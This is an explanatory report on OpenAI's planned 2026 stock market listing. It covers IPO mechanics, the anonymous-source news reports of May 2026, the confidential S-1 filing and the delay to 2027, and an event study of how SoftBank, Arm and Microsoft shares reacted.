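# OpenAI's plan for a September 2026 stock market listing

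## OpenAI, share listings and the events of 2026 in outline

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, a chatbot with more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit and has since become a business with shareholders, though a nonprofit still formally controls it. Sam Altman is its chief executive. At the end of March, OpenAI (2026) announced in *OpenAI raises $122 billion to accelerate the next phase of AI* that investors had agreed to put in $122 billion at a price that valued the whole company at $852 billion. The company still loses money, because building AI costs it more than its customers pay. It has never sold shares on a stock exchange, so people cannot buy them through an ordinary brokerage account. However, over $3 billion of the March money came from individuals who invested through their banks, and OpenAI said that several exchange-traded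 funds run by the investment firm ARK would include it.

In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal and Reuters reported that OpenAI might list its shares as early as September. OpenAI sent draft paperwork to the US securities regulator and announced this on 8 June, but no listing followed. Sam Altman told Fortune that the company would not list in 2026 (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). OpenAI went back to private investors instead, and *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (Reuters, 2026) reported some of the new money in early November. The same week OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expected the company to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

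### What an IPO is and who takes part

An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which the shares trade on an exchange such as the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq. Under US law, a company must register any sale of its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, or qualify for an exemption. Private funding rounds rely on exemptions, but a company that wants to sell to the general public has to register, usually on a form called the S-1. Most of an S-1 is the prospectus, which gives investors the company's accounts, its plans for the money and the risks of investing.

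A company can also begin by confidentially filing a draft S-1, which the SEC reviews before the public can see it. OpenAI did this in June. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork* (2026) reported that regulators would see the details of OpenAI's finances before prospective investors did, and that outsiders could not tell how many shares the company meant to sell.

A company sets the price of its shares on the advice of its underwriters, the banks that prepare the IPO and sell the shares. OpenAI's main underwriters were Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. In the one or two weeks before pricing, the company's managers and the banks hold a roadshow, a series of meetings with large investors, and the banks record how many shares each investor would buy and at what price.

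These people want different things, as the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* openly acknowledges. The company wants a high price, which brings in more money for the same number of shares, while the buyers want a low one. The underwriters have reasons to want either. Their fee is typically a percentage of the offering price, which gives them a reason to push it up, but they must also find buyers for every share, and those buyers are clients they hope to keep. A price somewhat below what the market would pay makes the shares easier to sell and gives the clients a quick profit.

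Most of that profit goes to institutions. Underwriters usually sell the bulk of an IPO to mutual funds, pension funds, insurers and rich individuals, and most small investors buy in the days after, at whatever price the shares have reached.

SEC staff check that the prospectus contains what the rules require and that a reader can understand it, and they can hold up the sale until the company fixes a gap. They do not judge the price or whether the shares are worth buying. Reuters reported that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion, as Oelofse (2026) noted in *OpenAI files IPO paperwork, eyes stock market debut*, but the SEC could have cleared the sale without assessing that figure.

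### Valuations and the float

News about private companies often quotes valuations, which are easy to misread. Suppose a company has 8 million shares, and its owners and a new investor agree that it is worth $80 million, or $10 a share. This is the pre-money valuation, the value before the new money comes in. The investor then pays $20 million for 2 million new shares. The company now has 10 million shares and an extra $20 million in cash, so its post-money valuation is $100 million, and the investor owns a fifth of it.

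OpenAI's $852 billion post-money valuation includes the $122 billion of new investment. The pre-money valuation was therefore $730 billion, and the March investors would together own about 14% of the company once all of their money had arrived. The $852 billion is the price of the newest shares multiplied by the total number of shares, and nobody has ever paid that amount for the whole company.

The same caution applies after an IPO. Suppose the invented company later lists by selling 1 million new shares to the public at $15 each. It raises $15 million, and with 11 million shares in total, its headline valuation is $165 million. At first, though, the public can trade only the 1 million new shares, about 9% of the total. The shares available for public trading are called the float. The founders, staff and early investors who hold the rest have usually signed a lock-up agreement, a promise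 not to sell for a set time, typically 180 days.

If eager buyers push the price to $18 on the first day, the investors who bought at $15 have made $3 million on paper, which the company might have raised by setting a higher price. A small float makes such jumps more likely because many buyers are competing for few shares. The price can also fall six months later, when the lock-up ends and 10 million more shares can come onto the market.

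### Measuring a company that publishes no accounts

A private company does not have to publish its accounts, so outsiders know about OpenAI's finances only from leaks and from figures the company chooses to release. It favors annualized revenue, which is revenue from a recent short period, usually a month, scaled up to a year. OpenAI said in March that it was taking in $2 billion a month, or $24 billion annualized. When a company is growing quickly, annualized revenue is well above its actual revenue over the past twelve months, and it will overstate the coming year's revenue if customers start to leave.

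Companies have no standard way to calculate annualized revenue. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, notes that they may scale up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and that OpenAI declined to tell her which method it uses. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, says that OpenAI adds income from active subscriptions to a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. If that is right, OpenAI's figure includes a forecast as well as scaled-up revenue, and two companies' annualized revenues may not be comparable.

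On the spending side, the usual measure is cash burn, the cash a company spends beyond what it takes in over a period. It differs from the loss in the accounts, which also counts costs that use no cash, such as shares given to employees. Neither measure captures OpenAI's computing commitments, its contracts and plans to buy chips, cloud services and data center capacity in future years. These commitments are a large part of the reason OpenAI keeps looking for new investors despite tens of billions in revenue.

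### Why a company lists, and why it may prefer not to

The obvious reason to list is to raise money. In its guidance for companies, the SEC puts this first among the motives, along with easier access to more capital later. It also mentions that owners and employees can sell their shares more easily, and that a listed company can use its stock to pay for acquisitions and attract staff. Being able to sell matters a lot to OpenAI's employees and early backers. While a company is private, they depend on tender offers, which are organized chances to sell some of their shares, and the company decides when these happen and how much each person may sell.

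OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, argued for listing in an April interview with the Associated Press, which the agency quoted again in Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). She said public markets are "much bigger than the private markets" and that a company gains credibility when the SEC oversees it and outsiders can check its balance sheet.

The first half of Friar's point holds better for the second and third time a company needs money than for the first. OpenAI's private round in March, the largest of the year, brought promises of $122 billion, more than either of the public offerings that followed. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, raised $85 billion in its June IPO, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, raised $81 billion in November. But $110 billion of OpenAI's round came from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank,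 according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026), and $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on a listing or a technical milestone. Without that $35 billion, the round was about the size of SpaceX's IPO. Very few private investors can commit that much, and a company that has already gone to them once may struggle to do it again.

In an opinion piece, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, Pejic (2026) goes further. He argues that cash buys better models and that Anthropic, now listed, can raise it on the stock market while OpenAI cannot. He may be overrating the advantage, since a listing helps only while investors are willing to pay a good price for the shares. If the share price slumps, a public company has to sell a larger stake for every dollar it raises, and it has to do so publicly.

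That exposure is one of the drawbacks of being public. A course outline from Santa Clara University also lists public financial records, higher accounting costs, a valuation that moves with the market and some loss of flexibility in running the business. Governance Intelligence, a trade publication, reports that executives who keep their companies private cite complicated rules, the risk of lawsuits and the burden of disclosure. A listed company must publish its accounts every quarter, and competitors can read them. New companies with less than $1.235 billion in annual revenue get lighter rules for up to five years. OpenAI's revenue was higher than that every month, so it would not have qualified.

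Many American companies seem to have weighed this up and decided not to list. The number of companies listed in the United States has fallen by roughly 40% since the mid-1990s, according to a February speech by SEC chairman Paul Atkins that Goodwin's *SEC Chairman Atkins Reinforces Focus on IPOs and Capital Formation* (2026) recounts. When OpenAI was considering a listing, Atkins wanted to reverse this decline, partly by requiring companies to disclose less. He also said in *Remarks by Chair Atkins on Revitalizing Public Markets* that public and private markets "can and should co-exist".

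OpenAI had its own reason to hesitate over a listing. In 2025 it became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. That duty remains after a listing, but the company gains many shareholders who bought for the return and can see the share price fall on the day the directors put the public purpose first. Altman told Fortune in September that the company must be able to make decisions that are not plainly good for its business or its shareholders.

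OpenAI's notice of 8 June, *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026), gave no date for a listing. It said that some of what OpenAI wanted to do was "likely easier as a private company", and described the filing as a way to keep the option of going public sooner. That description is fair, because a draft S-1 starts the regulator's review without committing the company to sell any shares.

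### Timeline of 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 March | OpenAI closes a private round with $122 billion in committed money, at a post-money valuation of $852 billion. |
| 18 May | A federal jury finds that Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, waited too long to sue over its conversion to a for-profit business, and the judge dismisses his case. |
| 20 May | The Wall Street Journal, Reuters and others report that OpenAI is preparing a confidential filing and hopes to list as early as September. |
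| 8 June | OpenAI announces that it has submitted a draft S-1, a week after Anthropic disclosed a filing of its own. |
| 12 June | SpaceX shares begin trading on Nasdaq. |
| 25 June | The New York Times reports that OpenAI is leaning toward a listing in 2027. |
| 12 September | Fortune publishes the interview in which Altman says "not 2026". |
| 19 November | Anthropic lists. |
| Early December | OpenAI is still private and plans to list sometime in 2027. |

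## What the reports of 20 May 2026 said, and on whose word

The Wall Street Journal was the first to report the story, on Wednesday 20 May. It said that OpenAI was working on a draft prospectus with bankers from Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and possibly other firms, and might file it confidentially as early as that Friday, 22 May. The newspaper attributed this to "people familiar with the matter", a phrase that doesn't show how many people spoke or whom they work for. CFO Brew, a newsletter for finance executives, quoted the Journal as saying that the goal was for OpenAI "to be ready to go public as early as September". The Journal's sources warned that the plans could still change. The Journal also reported, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV, that Altman was eager to start an IPO while Friar, the finance chief, thought it might need more time.

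In a short Reuters alert, Shetti relayed the Journal's story and added that Reuters could not verify it. Shetti and Biswas then reported, in *OpenAI aiming for speedy IPO, source says, as market awaits SpaceX filing*, that OpenAI would file in the coming weeks and hoped to list as early as September, citing one person. A longer version by Wang and Shetti followed the same day, with two sources for the September goal and the banks but still only one for the filing.

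Bloomberg also relied on one person. *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* (2026) mentioned the possible Friday filing but called the exact timing uncertain, and put the listing "sometime in the fall". The New York Times relied on two people who spoke without permission, and was the most careful about dates. In *Maker of ChatGPT chatbot, OpenAI, prepares to file to go public*, Isaac and Metz wrote that OpenAI was watching the stock market closely and that the timing of any filing was in flux. They described a September listing as possible only if OpenAI filed soon.

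The Financial Times and CNBC also reported the plan. Durán, in *OpenAI preparing imminent IPO filing eyeing September debut with GS, MS leading*, summarized the Financial Times report for the Australian news site Capital Brief. The Financial Times gave the same dates as the Journal, Friday for the filing and September for the listing. It added that OpenAI wanted a valuation above $1 trillion and that the schedule might depend on how SpaceX's shares performed. Durán also writes that OpenAI had hired the law firm Cooley. CNBC expected a filing as soon as that week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is about to file for an IPO*.

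| Outlet | Sources | Filing | Listing | Caveats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall Street Journal | "People familiar", no number | Days or weeks, possibly Friday | Ready as early as September | Plans fluid |
| Reuters, final version by Wang and Shetti | One for the filing, two for September and the banks | Coming weeks | As early as September | None about the dates |
| Bloomberg | One | Coming weeks, as soon as Friday | Sometime in the fall | Exact filing date uncertain |
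| New York Times, by Isaac and Metz | Two | Coming weeks | As soon as September, if OpenAI filed soon | Filing date in flux, OpenAI watching the market |
| Financial Times | Unnamed, at least two | As early as Friday | As soon as September | Market conditions, SpaceX's performance |
| CNBC | The Next Web mentions none | As soon as that week | Fall, possibly September | The Next Web mentions none |

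The six reports may not be independent confirmations, because every outlet kept its sources anonymous and the same two people could in principle have spoken to all of them. That would explain why the details match so closely, but they would match just as well if the sources were separate and the story was true. The best evidence that the reporters did more than copy one another comes from Reuters, which first said it could not verify the story, then found one source and later a second.

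Readers also could not tell whether the sources worked for OpenAI, a bank, a law firm or an investor. This matters because their stakes in a listing differ. For example, a banker earns a fee only if the sale goes ahead, while an OpenAI executive who wants to wait may gain from making the plan look rushed.

Other sites repeated the news with less caution. Engadget's *OpenAI may go public as soon as September* described the Times's "two people with knowledge of the matter" as "company insiders", which the Times had not claimed. The Journal had reported a goal of being ready to list by September, and a company that is ready can still decide against listing. By 7 June, Tech Times had changed that goal into a plan to list in its headline, *OpenAI Targets An IPO As Soon As September* (2026).

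### What OpenAI said

OpenAI gave several outlets the same two-sentence statement. The first sentence, as Quartz quoted it from the Journal, was that "we regularly evaluate a range of strategic options" as part of normal governance. The second was "Our focus remains on execution." OpenAI did not immediately answer Reuters.

OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the banks, the Friday filing or the September goal. Its statement would have been equally true whether the company was days or years from filing, because an IPO is a strategic option and most large companies evaluate several.

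OpenAI had said more on earlier occasions. When Reuters asked about an IPO in October 2025, a spokesperson replied that it was not the focus and that "we could not possibly have set a date". In April 2026, after reports that Altman and Friar disagreed, the two issued a joint statement calling such news "ridiculous", according to NDTV. Since OpenAI had been willing to dispute stories it disliked, its failure to dispute the reports on 20 May slightly supports them.

 

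It is at most a minor point, because US securities rules limit how a company may talk about an offering before it registers the shares, and lawyers usually advise saying as little as possible.

### The earlier reports

The idea of an OpenAI listing was at least seven months old by then. On 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI completed the restructuring that gave it ordinary shareholders, Altman said in a livestream that an IPO was "the most likely path for us", given how much capital the company would need. Two days later, Reuters published *Exclusive-OpenAI lays groundwork for juggernaut IPO at up to $1 trillion valuation* (2025), which cited three people. Some of them said that OpenAI was considering filing as soon as the second half of 2026. In early discussions, the company had looked at raising $60 billion or more. Friar had told associates that the company was aiming to list in 2027, while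 some advisers thought late 2026 was possible. Reuters credited the Journal with the first report of a possible 2027 listing.

Altman did not sound keen on running a public company. In remarks that Fortune (2025) published in December, he said "It's wonderful to be a private company", but added that OpenAI needed a lot of capital and would at some point "cross all of the shareholder limits". He probably meant the rule that requires a private company to publish accounts once it has more than a set number of shareholders. The Journal later described him as eager for an IPO, which is consistent with these remarks, since he could dislike running a public company and still want the capital.

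The next report, published by the Journal on 29 January 2026, gave an earlier date. It said OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter and had begun informal talks with banks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Preps Fourth-Quarter IPO and Builds Out Finance Team*. OpenAI had also hired a chief accounting officer, Ajmere Dale, and a finance executive, Cynthia Gaylor, to oversee investor relations. Investor relations, unlike accounting, is mostly a job for companies that are listed or expect to be. In April, Friar told the Associated Press that OpenAI was already measuring its revenue the way a listed company must, according to Fortune (2026). She declined to give a listing date.

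The May reports therefore added that two named banks were working on a draft, that a filing was expected within days or weeks, and that the listing was planned for September. Over seven months, the expected listing date had moved from 2027 to late 2026 and then to the start of the fall. It has since moved back to 2027, the year Friar was giving associates at the start of that period. Her date has held up best of those reported, although OpenAI could still miss it.

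### Why the news came out that day

On Monday 18 May the jury found against Musk, who had wanted the court to unravel OpenAI's for-profit company. The Journal published its report on Wednesday 20 May. Reuters published its own while SpaceX's public filing was still "expected later in the day", and by 7:17 p.m. New York time SiliconANGLE (2026) was reporting the revenue and losses in SpaceX's prospectus.

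The Next Web said the timing was "not accidental" and pointed to the verdict, which it wrongly placed on the previous weekend. One of the Financial Times's sources spoke of "gamesmanship" between the companies. Kat Liu, a vice president at the IPO research firm IPOX, told Reuters that the verdict had removed a major obstacle and probably gave OpenAI the confidence to speed up. She also thought that filing around the same time as SpaceX would take some of the scrutiny off OpenAI and make fund managers compare the two companies side by side.

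Liu's point about the verdict is reasonable. A prospectus has to warn investors about serious lawsuits, and few are more serious than one that might undo the company selling the shares. But the verdict can explain only why OpenAI might file in late May. The preparation must have begun well before the jury decided, because the bankers were already working on a draft by Wednesday and OpenAI had been hiring for the listing since at least January.

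Her argument about SpaceX is weaker. Fund managers could not have compared the two filings, because SpaceX's was public and OpenAI's would be confidential. A comparison would also bring OpenAI more scrutiny, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that SpaceX would draw attention away.

These are reasons for OpenAI to file at a certain time, but they don't explain why the plan leaked on 20 May. Someone at OpenAI may have wanted to draw attention away from SpaceX, whose filing was expected that day. But the timing may not have been planned. Bankers, lawyers and executives all knew about the draft, and a reporter who hears on Wednesday that a company may file on Friday will want to publish at once. None of the reports identified the people who had talked or their motives.

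The Journal's mention of Friar's doubts is slight evidence against OpenAI having planned the leak, since the company is unlikely to have wanted investors to read that its finance chief disagreed with the schedule. But the Journal may have known of those doubts from its earlier reporting. The evidence does not settle the question.

### What came true

The reports were right about the filing. On 8 June, 19 days after they appeared, OpenAI announced that it had "recently submitted" a confidential S-1. That fits the timing of "coming weeks" given by Reuters, Bloomberg and the Times.

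The reports are almost certainly right about the banks too, but OpenAI's announcement did not name them. That day, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI confidentially files for IPO, a week after Anthropic* (Ghaffary and Lipschultz, 2026) still cited people familiar with the matter for the roles of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. The financial news site investingLive lists JPMorgan as a third lead bank, without giving a source. A public prospectus would settle this, because its cover names the underwriters.

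The date of the filing remains unconfirmed. InvestingLive gives it as Friday 22 May, again without a source. PixelMind AI's *OpenAI Files Confidential S-1 With the SEC* gives the same date, credits Fortune with the news and claims that CNBC, Reuters and Axios corroborated it. Fortune published *The big questions looming over OpenAI's trillion-dollar IPO* (Nolan, 2026) that day, but the article does not support the claim. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) dates from 8 June, relies on OpenAI's announcement and gives no earlier filing date. The 22 May date most likely comes from the Journal's forecast of a filing "possibly as early as Friday", which later writers seem to have reported as fact.

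Other outlets may have dated the filing too late. Semafor wrote that OpenAI filed on Monday 8 June, the day of the announcement, but OpenAI's word "recently" suggests that it submitted the draft somewhat earlier. Tech Times still described the filing as in preparation on 7 June, though it may have been working from old reports. All that can be said with confidence is that OpenAI filed after the reports of 20 May and no later than 8 June.

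The exact day matters mainly because of the rivalry with Anthropic, which disclosed its own draft on 1 June. If OpenAI filed on 22 May, it may well have reached the SEC first and kept quiet about it for more than two weeks. If it filed in June, it was probably second. The filing date should become known if OpenAI goes ahead with a listing, because its earlier drafts will then become public.

The September date turned out to be wrong, though it is hard to say whose mistake it was. "As early as September" gives only the earliest possible date, so a later listing would not contradict it. OpenAI may well have had that goal in May and dropped it afterwards. But readers of the headlines would have expected a listing in the fall, and Altman ruled out any listing in 2026 before mid-September.

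There were hints of a delay by 8 June. OpenAI said in its announcement that a listing "may be a while", and Axios reported that the company was working toward a tender offer, which makes most sense for a company that expects to stay private for some time. InvestmentNews correctly concluded in its headline, *OpenAI files IPO registration, but don’t expect market debut to be imminent*, that a listing was not close. Bloomberg's sources were still talking about a listing in the fall.

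Prediction market traders were much more confident than the reporters. Before the Journal's story, traders on Kalshi gave OpenAI a 32% chance of listing before Anthropic, and afterwards they gave it 83%, according to The Next Web. On Polymarket, Anthropic's chance of going first fell from 69% to 20% within hours. The reports gave some grounds for a shift, since OpenAI appeared to be closer to filing than previously thought. But a draft filing does not commit a company to listing, and the reports that day included caveats that the plans were fluid and the timing uncertain.

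## How share prices reacted to the reports

OpenAI's shares do not trade on an exchange, so after the news of 20 May reporters looked at the share prices of listed companies that own part of OpenAI or do business with it, especially SoftBank Group, Masayoshi Son's Japanese investment company. On Thursday 21 May, the first day of trading in Tokyo after the reports, SoftBank's shares rose almost 20% to ¥5,993. It was their best day since 2000, according to Ground News' *SoftBank Rallies on OpenAI and SB Energy IPO Plans* (2026). They rose another 12% on Friday and set a record on Monday 25 May.

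Microsoft owns more of OpenAI than SoftBank does, but changes in OpenAI's value are harder to see in Microsoft's share price, because its holding is a small part of the company. Barchart valued the stake at $228 billion in mid-May, about 8% of Microsoft's market value. A 10% rise in OpenAI's value would add less than 1% to Microsoft's, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements. SoftBank's OpenAI shares were worth $79.6 billion at the end of March, as Quartz (2026) reported, and SoftBank bought $10 billion more on 1 April. SoftBank's own market value was about $180 billion on 20 May, so its OpenAI holding was equal to about half of it.

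SoftBank also owns about 87% of Arm, a British chip designer listed in New York. That stake was worth more than SoftBank's stake in OpenAI, and Arm's share price jumped during the same hours.

### Measuring the reaction

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much a piece of news moved a share price. They first work out how the share would probably have moved without the news, given what the wider market did that day, and then subtract this from the actual move:

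abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

The two constants come from the share's past behavior. β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually responds to the market, so a share with a beta of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%. α (alpha) is the share's average daily return after removing the market's influence, and is usually close to zero. The last step is to compare the abnormal return with the share's usual day-to-day variation, because an abnormal return of 5% means little for a share that often moves that much for no clear reason.

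SoftBank rose 19.85% on 21 May. Tokyo's broad Topix index rose 1.64%, according to *Japanese Stocks Surge as SoftBank Jumps 20%* (Samonte, 2026). Assuming an alpha of zero, SoftBank's abnormal return was about 18.2 percentage points with a beta of 1, or 16.6 with a beta of 2. The better-known Nikkei 225 index rose more than 3%, but it is a worse benchmark because SoftBank is one of its most heavily weighted members, so subtracting the index's return would partly subtract SoftBank's own.

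The same simple sum, with a beta of 1, gives these results for the companies in New York:

| Share | Session | Move | Market index | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | 20 May | +15.1% | Nasdaq +1.5% | +13.5 points |
| Arm | 21 May | +16.1% | Nasdaq +0.1% | +16.0 points |
| CoreWeave | 21 May, during trading | +4.0% | Nasdaq +0.1% | +3.9 points |
| SoftBank | 21 May, Tokyo | +19.9% | Topix +1.6% | +18.2 points |

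CoreWeave rents out computing power to AI companies, including OpenAI. Its gain is hard to interpret because MarketBeat (2026) listed several pieces of company news that week, among them a new loan facility, and investors in all AI suppliers also had Nvidia's results to consider.

Microsoft's shares traded at around $408 on 12 May and at $411.74 just after OpenAI announced its filing in June, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Sam Altman’s OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation* (2026). That is a gain of less than 1% over four weeks that included both the reports and the announcement.

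### What else happened overnight

An event study works best when only one thing happens. Many things happened on 20 May, and the time difference made their effects harder to separate. Tokyo's market closes in the middle of the night in New York and reopens in the New York evening, so the American trading day fell between two Tokyo sessions. Investors in Tokyo responded to all of that day's news at once on Thursday morning.

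Bloomberg had updated its report on OpenAI's plan by 3:20 p.m. in New York, 40 minutes before the market closed. SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed developer of power and data center projects, said the same day that it also planned to file confidentially for an American IPO. After the close, the chipmaker Nvidia reported record quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion, up 85% from a year earlier. President Trump had meanwhile told reporters that talks with Iran were in their "final stages", and the price of oil fell 5.7% (*Stock Market Update*, 2026). The fall in oil mattered in Japan, which imports nearly all of its supply.

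There were also local reasons for a rise. Samsung had averted a strike, which helped chip shares across Asia, and Japanese exports had grown faster than forecasters expected. *Nikkei 225 soars as Softbank stock surges, foreigners scoop Japan shares* (Nyaga, 2026) adds that foreigners had been buying Japanese shares heavily and that the yen was weak. SoftBank's shares had also fallen for five days in a row, so some buyers may have thought they were cheap.

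The financial press was unsure whether Nvidia's results or the OpenAI reports had lifted SoftBank's shares. During trading in Tokyo, the data site Trading Economics attributed a 16% gain to Nvidia's results. By the close the gain was nearly 20%, and Samonte, writing for the same site, attributed it to the OpenAI reports.

Shares in other Japanese technology companies also rose sharply, though those companies own no part of OpenAI. Ibiden, which makes parts for chip packages, gained 14.3%, and the chipmaker Renesas gained 11%. The five technology companies that Samonte names besides SoftBank rose by an average of 7.5%. If that was a normal gain for an AI-related share that day, SoftBank's abnormal return shrinks from 18 points to 12. The comparison is slightly biased against the OpenAI explanation, because Samonte chose companies whose shares had done well.

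### How much of the gain OpenAI can explain

SoftBank gained roughly $35 billion in market value on Thursday, according to Invezz's *Can SoftBank's 32% two-day rally actually hold?* (2026). If all of this came from a higher value for OpenAI, OpenAI's value would have to rise by roughly $35 billion divided by the fraction of the company that SoftBank owns.

News stories in May often gave SoftBank's stake in OpenAI as 13%, but it was probably still about 11%. SoftBank owned about 11% in December, according to SoftBank Group's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). Its stake would reach about 13% only after it invested another $30 billion in three equal payments, according to SoftBank Group's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026). By May it had made only the first payment, and the new shares issued to other investors in the round had diluted its stake.

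For this calculation, though, 13% is arguably the better number, because SoftBank had already agreed to buy the remaining shares at the price set in February and would profit if they rose in value too. A gain of $35 billion on a 13% stake means that OpenAI's value rose by about $270 billion, or 32% above its $852 billion valuation. With 11%, the increase would have to be about $320 billion, or 37%.

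Either figure would value OpenAI at more than $1.1 trillion, which is a lot to infer from reports that were mostly about dates. Investors had known for months about the $1 trillion target and the plan to list in late 2026, so the main news on 20 May was that a filing was close and the listing might come some weeks sooner. Even if investors had become certain of a $1 trillion price, SoftBank's share of the increase would have been only $19 billion.

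Microsoft's share price provides similar evidence. A 32% rise in OpenAI's value would have added about $73 billion, or 2.4%, to Microsoft's market value. Microsoft gained less than that over the following weeks, although other news could have hidden the effect.

Arm accounts for much more of the rise. Its shares climbed 15.05% to $256.73 in New York on 20 May, according to Wallstreetcn's *Arm's Total Market Cap Surpasses $300 Billion for the First Time* (2026), which added about $36 billion to Arm's market value. SoftBank owns 87% of Arm, so its stake had gained about $31 billion before Tokyo opened on Thursday, nearly as much as SoftBank's own market value rose that day.

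Arm's shares also rose that day, but the OpenAI news probably contributed little. Investors bought chip shares from the opening bell, and the main American chip index rose 4.5%. Reuters' *Wall Street rises as chip stocks rally ahead of Nvidia results* (2026) listed Arm among the big gainers and did not mention OpenAI. The research firm Bernstein had begun covering Arm on 18 May with a price target about 45% above the market price. Benzinga's *A New Chipmaker Just Topped Micron's 2026 Return, Thanks To Nvidia* (2026) attributes Arm's 38% rise in three sessions to Bernstein, Nvidia and Arm's own recent results.

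Friday's trading in Tokyo gives a rough estimate of how much of SoftBank's 20% rise on Thursday came from Arm. Arm's shares had jumped again overnight, to $298, adding $38 billion to the value of SoftBank's stake, and the OpenAI story was by then a day old. SoftBank rose 12%, or about $26 billion, which is 68 cents for every dollar that its Arm stake had gained. At the same rate, the stake's $31 billion gain on Thursday would have lifted SoftBank by $21 billion. The other $14 billion of Thursday's $35 billion rise, or about 8 of the 20 percentage points, would be due to OpenAI, SB Energy, hopes for a deal with Iran and everything else.

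This is a crude estimate based on two days of data. If investors were still buying on the OpenAI news on Friday, the rate of 68 cents is too high and the $14 billion is too low. Still, the estimate is hard to reconcile with the claim in The Next Web's *SoftBank hits a fresh record* that the rise came "almost entirely from a single source", meaning OpenAI. Over the two days, SoftBank gained about $61 billion and its Arm stake gained $69 billion.

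### SoftBank's discount

SoftBank's shareholders could also gain from an OpenAI listing even if OpenAI doesn't become more valuable. Like most holding companies, SoftBank trades for less than its net asset value, which is the value of everything it owns minus its net debt. Analysts call the gap the discount. Digital Look's *SoftBank profits soar to 32bn as OpenAI bet bears fruit* reported that SoftBank put its net asset value at over $300 billion on 12 May. Its market value eight days later was about $180 billion, a discount of around 40%. Kirk Boodry and Chris Muckensturm of Bloomberg Intelligence put the discount lower, in the high 20s, according to Invezz.

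They thought listing OpenAI and SB Energy could narrow the gap. Hiroki Takei, a strategist at Resona Holdings, later gave one reason: investors find SoftBank hard to value because it owns stakes in hundreds of companies with no market price. A daily share price for OpenAI would give one of the biggest of these stakes a market value. A listing would also make it easier for SoftBank to sell OpenAI shares or borrow against them, and it had borrowed heavily to pay for its stake.

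On paper, this effect is large enough to matter. SoftBank's OpenAI shares were worth about $90 billion at the March price. If investors were valuing them at 40% less, or $54 billion, removing the discount would add $36 billion, slightly more than SoftBank's whole gain on Thursday. Cutting the discount from 40% to 30% would add $9 billion, well under the $14 billion that Arm does not seem to explain.

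Listing OpenAI would not completely remove the discount on SoftBank's shares. The best evidence is Arm, which is already listed. According to SoftBank Group's *Net Asset Value per Share* (2026), its Arm stake was worth ¥49.9 trillion on 30 June, after subtracting the loans secured on it, yet the whole of SoftBank had a market value of only ¥34 trillion. Vey-Sern Ling of the Swiss bank UBP gives the usual explanation, that shareholders in a parent company rarely receive the full value of what it owns.

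The discount also did not narrow in the weeks when a fall listing seemed likely. By 23 June SoftBank's net asset value had grown to ¥74 trillion, mostly because of Arm, while its market value was ¥37 trillion, a discount of 50%, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) AGM 2026 summary* (2026). Investors may have doubted that Arm's new share price would last, which could have hidden a smaller discount on OpenAI, but the figures don't show one.

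### The fall in June

SoftBank's shares kept rising until 3 June, when they closed above ¥8,300, two-thirds higher than two weeks earlier. The next day they fell more than 10%. Sina Finance's *OpenAI竞争对手推进IPO计划 软银股价在近期大涨后回落* (2026) linked the fall to news from OpenAI's rivals. SpaceX had just said how much stock it would sell, and Anthropic had announced its confidential filing that Monday. Both might now raise money for data centers more easily than OpenAI. Some investors, though, were probably just taking profits after such a steep rise.

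SoftBank shares fell 11.3% to ¥6,317 on the morning of 26 June, after the New York Times reported that OpenAI was leaning toward a listing in 2027, according to InfoQuest's *หุ้น SoftBank ร่วงแรงเช้านี้ หลังข่าว OpenAI เล็งเลื่อน IPO* (2026). Quartz put the day's fall at more than 12% and called it the largest intraday drop in over three months. The Decoder's *Altman won't go public for less than $1 trillion* put it at 13% and, citing Bloomberg, called it the steepest fall since August 2024. Both descriptions can be true if one refers to the day's low and the other to the closing price.

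The fall cut SoftBank's market value by roughly $30 billion. If a drop in OpenAI's value were the only cause, OpenAI would have had to lose more than a quarter of its worth over a delay of perhaps a year, which is as hard to believe as the 32% gain in May. But the delay was also a bigger surprise than the May reports, and it meant SoftBank would have to wait longer before it could easily sell OpenAI shares, with a $40 billion loan to repay by March 2027. Takei told Bloomberg that the delay "naturally dampens" hopes of a smaller discount.

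In June, too, the fall in Arm's value explains only part of SoftBank's decline. Between 23 and 30 June, the value of SoftBank's Arm stake fell by about 3% and its net asset value by about 2%. SoftBank's market value fell by 8%, widening its discount to net asset value from 50% to 53%. SoftBank thus fell much more than its publicly traded assets, as would be expected if investors had become more pessimistic about OpenAI. However, these figures cover a whole week, during which SoftBank's shares rose before they fell.

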